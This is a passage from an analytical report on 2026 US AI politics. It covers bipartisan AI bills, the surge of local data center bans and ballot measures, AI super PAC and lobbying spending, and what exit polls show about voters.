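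Casar won several rounds of applause, including one for promising to ban AI systems "too powerful for humans to control". Sanders told AI executives to stop pouring money into super PACs. Janssen saw enthusiasm for taking on the industry but no clear plan for turning it into law. Janssen also thought the short speeches by House members showed how divided Congress was.

The conference followed other joint efforts. In March, Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups issued a declaration of 34 principles broad enough to be easy to sign, including keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). A Future of Life Institute official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck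 were fighting for the same thing.

Professional advocates have helped to bring the two sides together. The Inquirer reported that, before the populist backlash gave safety groups a new opening, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to get elite institutions to worry about extinction. This advocacy doesn't make the backlash fake, although Sacks implies that it does. The Seismic Foundation, which also works on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction below job losses and harm to human relationships, the subjects populists talk about most.

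### The bills Hawley sponsors with Democrats

Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut is Hawley's main partner on AI. The table lists their joint bills and two that Hawley introduced with other Democrats.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Stop AI companies from using the law that shields websites from lawsuits over users' posts | Cruz blocked a quick vote in December 2023 |
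| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Let people sue companies that train AI on their data or creative work without consent | Introduced in July 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | Introduced in September 2025; sponsors still seeking a vote a year later |
| AI LEAD Act | Dick Durbin, Hawley | Let people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other products | Introduced in September 2025 |
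| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human | Passed committee 22–0 in April 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley, Warner | Make large employers report layoffs caused by AI | Introduced in November 2025 |
| GRID Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Make data centers supply their own power | Introduced in February 2026 |

The Risk Evaluation Act is the most ambitious of these. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in the testing program or pay at least $1 million a day. The act's "adverse AI incidents" include loss of control, use by foreign adversaries, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". That wording appeals to people with many different concerns, though no laboratory can test a model for its effect on the labor market. According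 to Solender, Hawley and Blumenthal argued in a September letter to congressional leaders that industry-led testing was not enough.

The GUARD Act has made the most progress. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously as bereaved parents watched. Even Cruz voted yes, so child safety can win over Republicans who oppose most other AI rules. Hawley told Fox News that the industry had lobbied hard against the bill at the last minute (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*). Civil liberties groups called some of the bill's language too broad (The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*). A House version also has a sponsor from each party, Blake Moore of Utah and Valerie Foushee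 of North Carolina (IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*).

The GRID Act would require new data centers to use power sources separate from the public grid and give existing ones ten years to leave it, according to E&E News. Hawley told the outlet that voters would punish a Congress that ignored their electricity bills.

These bills are limited evidence of a populist alliance because Hawley's partners are mostly mainstream Democrats. Blumenthal spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general and has a prosecutor's interest in consumer protection, and Warner made a fortune in mobile phones before entering politics. Sanders isn't a lead sponsor of any of the seven. The bills suggest that a Republican populist can work with Democrats who favor lawsuits and consumer protection, which is useful but less surprising than an alliance between Bannon and Sanders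 would be.

### How far the agreement goes

Populists on the left and right agree most clearly that the federal government should not block state AI laws unless it offers something better. They also agree that companies should pay when their products hurt people and that chatbots should not be allowed to manipulate children. All three positions fit an ordinary suspicion of big companies, and populists can hold them without agreeing on what kind of country AI should help to build.

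Populists in the two parties have a harder time agreeing on labor. The Power for the People Act, a data center bill led by Chris Van Hollen and supported by Blumenthal, would require locally prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships, according to Van Hollen's office. These terms attract unions but put off most Republicans. Hawley is a partial exception. He worked with Democrat Cory Booker on a 2025 bill to speed up first contracts for newly unionized workers, but one unusually pro-union Republican can't supply the votes that a bill like Van Hollen's needs.

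Civil rights and speech divide the two sides more deeply. Progressives want to stop software from discriminating against job applicants or tenants, while many conservatives think such rules train AI to give politically acceptable answers. A conservative columnist in The Blaze was delighted to agree with Sanders about AI's power, then asked for guarantees of free speech and for "objectivity, neutrality, and accountability". Sanders could endorse those demands, but the two sides would disagree over whether a particular model was neutral.

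The populists also disagree about who should hold power over AI. Sanders wants a permanent federal regulator and is interested in public ownership. Bannon's group asked for a review run by Trump's White House, the arrangement that Warner and the other four Democrats consider unpredictable. Allen told the Dallas audience that the only solution was "big daddy gummint", but many conservatives would want the government's role to be limited to one task and to end once that task was done. Lawsuits are an easier compromise because they need no new agency, which may be why liability appears in so many of Hawley's bills.

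The two sides want nearly opposite things on China. Sanders wants American and Chinese scientists to work together, while Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut American AI development off from China.

### Why stopping a bill is easier

Opponents of a bill don't have to agree on an alternative. Sanders could oppose the moratorium on state AI laws because he wanted stricter rules everywhere, while Ron DeSantis and some Utah Republicans wanted to write their own rules. Passing a new law requires agreement on a single text, and any clause can lose votes. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told Raw Story (2026) that even colleagues who accepted some federal preemption couldn't agree on how much.

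Blocking a measure also took fewer votes than passing one. Democrats could strike a clause from the budget bill with the help of Hawley and three other Republicans, but they would have needed many more Republican votes to get their own bill past a filibuster or a veto.

Populists were only part of the coalition that defeated preemption. The 99–1 vote didn't test their resolve, because Cruz had already given up. Hawley voted for the budget bill later that day, once the clause was gone, and nobody knows whether he would have voted against Trump's tax cuts to protect state AI laws. The defense bill is somewhat better evidence of their resolve. According to *AI regulation delays plague Congress* (Everett, 2025), disagreement among Republicans helped keep the moratorium out of it.

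Populists have had much less influence over what gets a vote. John Thune controlled the Senate floor, and Johnson sent the House home in September without acting on frontier AI. Bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month, and it was unclear whether negotiators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The GUARD Act's 22–0 vote suggests that at least one of Hawley's bills could pass easily if leaders scheduled it. Some senators, however, may have voted yes because they expected leaders not to schedule it.

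From January, a narrow bill on liability or children could plausibly win the four Republican votes Democrats will need to end a Senate filibuster. Hawley, Kennedy and Cramer have all rejected Trump's dismissal of the danger, and their terms run until at least 2029, so Democrats might need only one more. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans, so for anything Trump strongly opposes, Democrats will need several who have so far said very little about AI.

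## Data centers, local governments and ballot measures

Opponents of a data center need only three votes on a five-member city council, which may well meet next week. A bill in Congress usually needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto it. This difference is a large part of why opposition to AI has become binding law faster in towns and counties than in Congress.

Local governments can also use their existing zoning and permit powers, without a new AI statute. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed out in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) that the federal government plays little part in permit decisions. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that this makes data centers a convenient target for people with wider fears about AI. These people can fight a company's permits even though they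 can't stop it from releasing a model.

Residents can sometimes overrule a council that supports a data center. In February 2026 the council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote, and by March 20 they had filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A group that wanted a statewide ban on large data centers needed 413,487 signatures by July. It postponed its attempt until 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval* (2026).

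### Bans and pauses on construction

Local governments passed more than 300 bans and moratoriums on building data centers between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026, according to Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026). By October 7, the number was nearly 500, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, so the growth between them is approximate.

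Local data center bans have stopped little construction relative to their number. When there were a little over 300 bans, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported that they were holding up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. One reason is that many governments now act before any developer has proposed a project, as Data Center Watch (2026) found in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. A count of delayed projects also leaves out developers who considered a hostile county and never applied.

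Some projects have shrunk or failed. The Wilmington developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, months before the vote. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary said an AI data center project would get smaller after legislators demanded cuts, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

States have moved more slowly than local governments. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) reported that at least 11 states were considering pauses on construction in the spring. Maine's legislature passed a pause that would have lasted until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it while conceding that a pause would be "appropriate", according to MultiState. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on building large data centers, the first statewide moratorium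 of its kind. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to follow.

### The votes of November 3

Port Washington, Wisconsin, apparently held the first municipal referendum on data centers only in April, over a data center that Trump supported (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum*). Sixty-six percent voted to require public approval for large tax-incentive districts.

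Seven months later, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on a single day, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47. Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio, so they must differ elsewhere. In both, opponents of data centers lost only one measure, in Harwood, North Dakota. Ballotpedia also counted 46 wins out of 47, but its figure includes votes from earlier in the year, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

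About 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, and 73% chose the more restrictive side. The table shows the average for each kind of measure.

| Kind of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Financial conditions for a developer seeking tax breaks | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
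| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium on construction | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| New procedure that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The seven moratoriums on construction were all in Maine, where towns did for themselves what Mills had refused to do for the state.

Lundry concludes that naming data centers on the ballot helped opponents, who averaged 76% when the words appeared and 64% when they didn't. The wording may have mattered, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. Five of the nine measures without the words were general planning rules, which voters angry about data centers have less reason to support.

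The Ohio results show how organized campaigners can spread a policy. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that a group called Conserve Ohio helped ten cities and villages put data center restrictions in their charters, and that all ten measures passed. Many of the Ohio measures used the same 25-megawatt threshold.

### Monterey Park, Piqua and Harwood

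Earlier in 2026, voters in Monterey Park, a city in heavily Democratic Los Angeles County, banned data centers by 10,321 to 1,362. Only another public vote can lift the ban. The campaign grew out of a fight over one proposed site. The reasons given in the ballot measure were air quality, drinking water, public health, and electricity and water rates, which would apply to many kinds of industrial building.

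Voters in Piqua, a city of 20,000 in a heavily Republican part of western Ohio, went further on November 3. They prohibited data center development and removed three members of the city commission, according to *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026). Meta plans a $1 billion data center in the city that could use up to 1.4 gigawatts. The three commissioners, including the mayor, had all supported the project, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Local officials who approve a data center can lose their jobs over it within months, which rarely happens to members of Congress over a vote on AI.

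Harwood, which has about 940 residents, is also in a Republican state. Michael Swartz, the resident who led the campaign for the ballot measure, said people there learned of a large data center about three weeks before construction began in September 2025. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Harwood's mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, Applied Digital, that July. The company replied that it holds many more public meetings than the law requires.

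Swartz's measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large industrial project. It lost 325 to 105. Mayor Blake Hankey objected that the reviews would cost too much for such a small city and would affect other businesses (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026). Supporters of the measure blamed its defeat on the campaign against them (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026). The result was only a modest win for the industry, because the measure would not have affected Applied Digital's existing project.

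### How opinion changed between 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 a poll by Heatmap, a climate news site, found 44% of Americans in favor of data centers and 42% against. Fortune (2025) described the question as whether people would welcome one nearby. By May 2026 about 70% told Gallup they opposed building data centers in their area (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). The pollsters and questions differ, but the 28-point rise in opposition is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

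Democrats are more opposed to local data centers than Republicans are. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose a data center in their community. By November, a CBS News exit poll put the figures at 87% and 62%.

Opposition to data centers also grows as the location gets closer to home. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers in the country as a whole, they split 40% to 40%. Opposition rose to 52% for data centers in New Jersey and 65% for data centers in their own town.

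How much voters cared is harder to measure. In late October, the polling company TrueDot.ai tested two versions of the question on 1,952 registered voters. It asked a random half how much the candidates' views on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those views had affected their choice at all, and 33% said yes. OpenAI, which wants more data centers, paid for the survey, but the random split makes the 24-point difference hard to dismiss. In the same survey, 3% named data centers as their most important issue.

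### Advertising by both parties

Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million from January through August 2026 on ads that mentioned data centers, according to an NPR analysis that MPR News published. The ads covered races for governor, the House and the Senate. About $32 million of that went to governors' races, which makes sense because governors influence the permits.

The parties spent almost equally, with over $22 million supporting Republicans and over $21 million supporting Democrats. But more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where much of the advertising attacked one Republican candidate for governor in a primary he lost. Outside Georgia, NPR's figures imply that Democrats spent roughly $19 million and Republicans about $11 million.

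Ads from both parties complained about tax breaks and electricity bills. In Wisconsin, a group supporting David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor, spent $634,795 on an ad promising that he would stop data centers from raising energy bills. His Republican opponent, a close Trump ally, called him "data center David Crowley", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*.

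### The case for building

Supporters say data centers bring growth, jobs and a larger tax base (Scott 2026, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*). Trump said in August that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one because the jobs and taxes were "enormous". He also considers data centers essential to beating China in AI. Construction unions agree that data centers create jobs. According to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy 2026), union members often go to crowded council meetings to answer complaints, but technology executives rarely do.

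Data centers create construction work, but it ends when the building is finished. The argument that they bring in tax revenue depends on how much the state has given up in tax breaks. Texas forgoes more than $1 billion a year through its tax break for data centers. A town may collect plenty of property tax while the state as a whole gets a poor deal.

The argument about China is weak in any one town, because a developer that one council turns away can usually build somewhere else, but it gets stronger if most places refuse. A local ban keeps noise and truck traffic out of town, but residents' electricity bills may still rise if the company builds in the next county and buys power from the same utility.

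### How Trump and the governors responded

Trump kept defending data centers, though he admitted they could use "a little public relations help". His administration's main concession was a pledge by companies to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their projects need. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon have signed it. State utility commissions still decide how most of these costs are divided among customers. In November Democrats won control of Georgia's elected commission for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which data centers' effect on electricity bills was a major issue.

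Governors of both parties pulled back their support for data centers. In Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro, a Democrat who had spent years trying to attract them, imposed new rules on them after his Republican challenger accused him of "rolling out the red carpet". Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey, also a Democrat, stopped taking applications for the state's data center sales tax exemption. In Texas, Greg Abbott, a Republican who had called his state the center of AI development, promised to end its tax break for data centers and in September told the state's environmental regulator to halt their permits.

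Abbott still lost to Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium on data center construction in Texas until the legislature passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The incoming Democratic governors of Georgia and Maine also want statewide pauses. Texas and Georgia will have divided governments in 2027, so lasting restrictions there will need Republican votes.

### Whether these were votes about AI

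Representative Greg Casar called the backlash an "early tremor" of a larger revolt against AI. Lundry thinks that voters were mainly angry about the cost of living and that data centers were the one part of it they could see and vote against.

The polls mostly support Lundry. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Stockton's results also support Lundry, since someone whose main objection is to AI has little reason to mind a data center less when it is in another state. Still, AI harms tied for second, and people who distrust AI may find it easier to complain about water than about AI at a zoning hearing.

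Some of the anger was about secrecy. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. In Festus, Missouri, a Republican won a county primary after criticizing how officials had communicated about a local project, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. Party loyalty can't explain the result because no Democrat was running.

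The places that voted were also not a random sample. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the November measures began as citizens' petitions. A petition usually needs organized opponents, and often a nearby project to oppose. Residents who were happy with their town's data centers had little reason to seek a vote. In some other towns, opponents tried to get a vote and failed. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives, and campaigners in Joplin collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed.

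This selection probably inflated the margins more than it changed which side won. In the typical November vote, the restrictive side got about 77%, not far above the 70% opposition Gallup found nationally. Both the votes and Gallup's question were about having a data center nearby, so neither number measures support for regulating AI models.

None of the November measures would require companies to test models, report accidents or protect children from chatbots. A company could deal with the most common complaint by paying the full cost of its electricity, without changing its AI.

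## Campaign money and voters in the 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million trying to influence races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money if it does not coordinate with candidates. Some of these groups want light regulation and others want strict regulation, so the total does not measure the strength of either side.

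### The networks and their donors

The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with a promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" (Fortune, 2025). It supports a single national framework that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists donations of $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network disclosed $80.8 million in donations and spent $37.6 million on 50 races, through separate arms for Democrats, Republicans and candidates who favor data centers.

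In April the network claimed a higher total, saying that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public filings can't confirm the figure, partly because an affiliated nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Filings can also obscure where money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes an Intercept finding that the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog considers a breach of disclosure rules.

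Viewers of the network's ads might not learn that the network ran them because of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one ad that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China". When a candidate wins with ads like that, the result is weak evidence of what voters think about AI regulation.

Public First, the main rival network, supports stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that the network had spent $23.3 million on 14 races shortly before the election. It also notes that critics suspect Anthropic, the network's best-known backer, of seeking rules that would help its own business.

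Transformer, a publication on AI policy, lists two gifts from Anthropic totaling $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network. But Anthropic barred the group from using the first $20 million to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic employees personally gave the network's lead super PAC about $3.2 million, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei.

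The nonprofit also sent nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic arm between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If the nonprofit followed Anthropic's condition, most of that money came from donors it has not named. The condition may also matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's other work, which frees other donors' money for campaigns.

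Meta set up its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a small online tracker, found that by about late June a national committee held $45 million and a California committee held $20 million, and that both were dormant. Two other Meta committees had spent $1.9 million in Texas and Illinois.

### Lobbying

Washington lobbyists received a record sum of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That one-year total exceeds what AI super PACs spent over the whole two-year election cycle.

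Quarterly filings show which companies spend the most on lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that from April through June 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million from July through September. From April through September, Meta spent more on lobbying than Leading the Future spent on the general election.

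The company figures cover all of a firm's lobbying, which for Meta includes privacy and energy as well as AI. They also combine money spent supporting rules with money spent opposing them, because filings don't separate the two. Anthropic's lobbyists, for example, discussed AI safety standards and export controls with officials.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal filings that the two networks spent $21.3 million, about $8 million opposing Bores and $13 million supporting him. The total was 42% of what they spent on all primaries.

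Counting all the pro-regulation super PACs raises the support for Bores to $19 million and total AI-related spending to $27 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also gave $10 million to help the favorite, Micah Lasher, another Democratic state legislator.

Lasher won with 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supported a moratorium on building data centers, so Leading the Future defeated its target, but the winner did not oppose regulation.

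Neither network got quite what it wanted. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's co-founder, Josh Vlasto, said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

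Bores's allies saw the loss as a near success. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, but he finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Calvin's account may be right, but Bores's supporters spent much more than his attackers, and either the support or the attacks could have made him better known. The side that spent more because of AI lost, which is some evidence against the idea that money decides these races. But the favorite won with $10 million from a donor who wasn't involved in the AI dispute, so the result doesn't show that the AI money had no effect.

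### Close races in November

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million in the bank. The final share spent on contested races was probably a little higher, because Leading the Future bought more ads in the last days.

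The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive general election lost. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won 51.1% to 46.7%.

The Ohio Senate race was a much larger defeat for technology money, but the money came from the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto super PACs spent more than $64 million to stop Democrat Sherrod Brown, who beat Republican Jon Husted by about five points. AI still came up, because Brown's ads called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", as Lundry recounts.

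Counts of technology money in elections often combine crypto and AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by either industry's super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races that news organizations had called by the morning after the election. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races, but about 86% of that was crypto money in Ohio, so the total provides almost no information about AI.

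White's descriptions of each race make it possible to separate crypto money from AI money. Three of the nine losses, in Ohio, Texas and one Wisconsin district, involved only crypto money. AI groups spent money in the other nine of the 12 races. The side they backed lost six and won two, and they took opposite sides in the ninth. The table lists those nine races and adds two close ones from Sataua. Some of the money went to the candidates' primaries.

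| Race | AI group and whom it helped | AI money | Outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance, for Don Davis (D) by opposing Buckhout | $612,000 | Won |
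| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th | Public First, for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, for Manny Rutinel (D) by opposing Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000 | Won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers (R) | $1 million | Lost |
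| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future and possibly others, for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |

Guardrails Alliance is a group of technology workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group. Its Kansas ad promoted AI and warned that Democrats would regulate it for their own benefit.

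The candidates' party predicts these results much better than the groups' views on AI do. Nine of the ten Republicans lost, including two of the three whom Public First supported, and all three Democrats won. Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public polls had suggested. A group that relied on those polls to pick Republicans in close seats was likely to lose most of those races, whatever its views on AI.

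### How safe seats produce a high success rate

Political groups can make their records look good by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. The clearest example from 2026 is Fairshake, the main crypto network. According to Citation Needed, Leading the Future explicitly copied Fairshake's model and shares a strategist with it.

Fairshake's spokesman claimed that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how competitive they were. (White's categories add up to 92 races, one fewer than Fairshake's count.)

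| Kind of race | Races | Fairshake's side won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Total | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Fairshake's 92% success rate gives almost no evidence that its money helped. If the money had no effect and Fairshake had picked its side in the 18 competitive races by flipping a coin, it would still have expected to win all 74 easy races and 9 of the others, for a success rate of 90%.

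White's *Election results* examines 88 seats where crypto or AI super PACs spent money in the primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the money went to the winning side, because the races they lost were more expensive on average.

Leading the Future's spokesman described its success differently in July, saying it was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, a donation to a candidate who was likely to win anyway isn't wasted, because the winner will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped. Campaign finance filings can't show whether the money changes those votes.

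OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That reading is generous, because the candidate its own network spent the most on lost.

### What voters told the exit polls

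Three large surveys covered voters' views on AI or data centers. The results look inconsistent at first, mostly because the questions and reported categories differ.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers as a factor in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, another 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | "AI data centers" as a factor | About 25% crucial |
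| CBS News exit poll | Data centers as a factor | Major for over half |
| NBC News poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |

The shares who answered "crucial" are nearly the same in the NBC and AP polls, though NBC's combined 56% looks much larger than the AP's figure. The AP surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), so its estimate should be fairly precise. The television networks have traditionally shared their exit polling, so the NBC and CBS results may not be independent.

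NBC's question also combined AI with data centers, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about losing control of AI could both answer "crucial". None of these results measures how many people voted for stricter rules on AI models.

The 56% is modest compared with the figures for other issues. In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters said government corruption was a crucial or major factor, 89% said the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. As in the polls described earlier, far fewer people named the issue when they had to choose, only 3% in NBC's October poll. In the TrueDot survey that OpenAI paid for, 10% wanted Washington to make data centers a priority in 2027, compared with 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery costs.

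In all three surveys, roughly three-quarters of voters opposed having a data center in their community. CBS found that 78% of independents were opposed, along with the large majorities of Democrats and Republicans described earlier. These party figures don't measure how much the issue matters to voters.

### Why the polls can't show that AI decided seats

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most voters who opposed local data centers backed Democrats, and concluded that this opposition helped Democratic candidates. But the pattern doesn't show that data centers changed anyone's vote, because these voters might have backed Democrats anyway.

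In a hypothetical electorate of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, the CBS figures imply that 87 Democrats and 62 Republicans would oppose a local data center. If everyone voted for their own party, Democrats would get 58% of the opponents' votes (87 of 149) and 25% of everyone else's (13 of 51). This 33-point gap would appear without anyone switching sides.

In Ohio, CBS found that opponents of local data centers voted for Brown, but Brown also led heavily among independents, younger voters and people who thought the economy was bad (CBS News (2026)). Many voters belong to several of these groups, so here too the exit poll can't show which of their opinions led them to vote for Brown.

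Views of Trump also make it harder to tell how much data centers affected the vote. How people feel about a president usually predicts their midterm vote better than their opinion on any single issue. Trump was also the best-known defender of data centers, so some voters may have turned against them because he supported them. Even Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), which argues that the issue hurt Republicans badly, concedes that Trump was unpopular on nearly every subject and that no single issue explains the size of the Democratic win.

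Still, data centers could have mattered in a close race. Andrews won South Carolina by 4.4 points, a margin that 2.2% of voters could have erased by switching to Graham. If 3% of the state's voters cared most about data centers, as in the national poll, nearly three-quarters of them would have had to switch from Graham to Andrews to account for the whole margin. That seems unlikely, but South Carolina's share may have been higher, and people can change their vote over an issue that isn't their top concern.

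Results for individual candidates were mixed. Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which left little to distinguish Democrats on the issue. Campaigns in difficult districts may also have been more likely to run such ads.

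A poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). That suggests Democrats have some reason to keep talking about data centers, but it doesn't show that the advantage won them any seats.

### Whether money blocks AI laws

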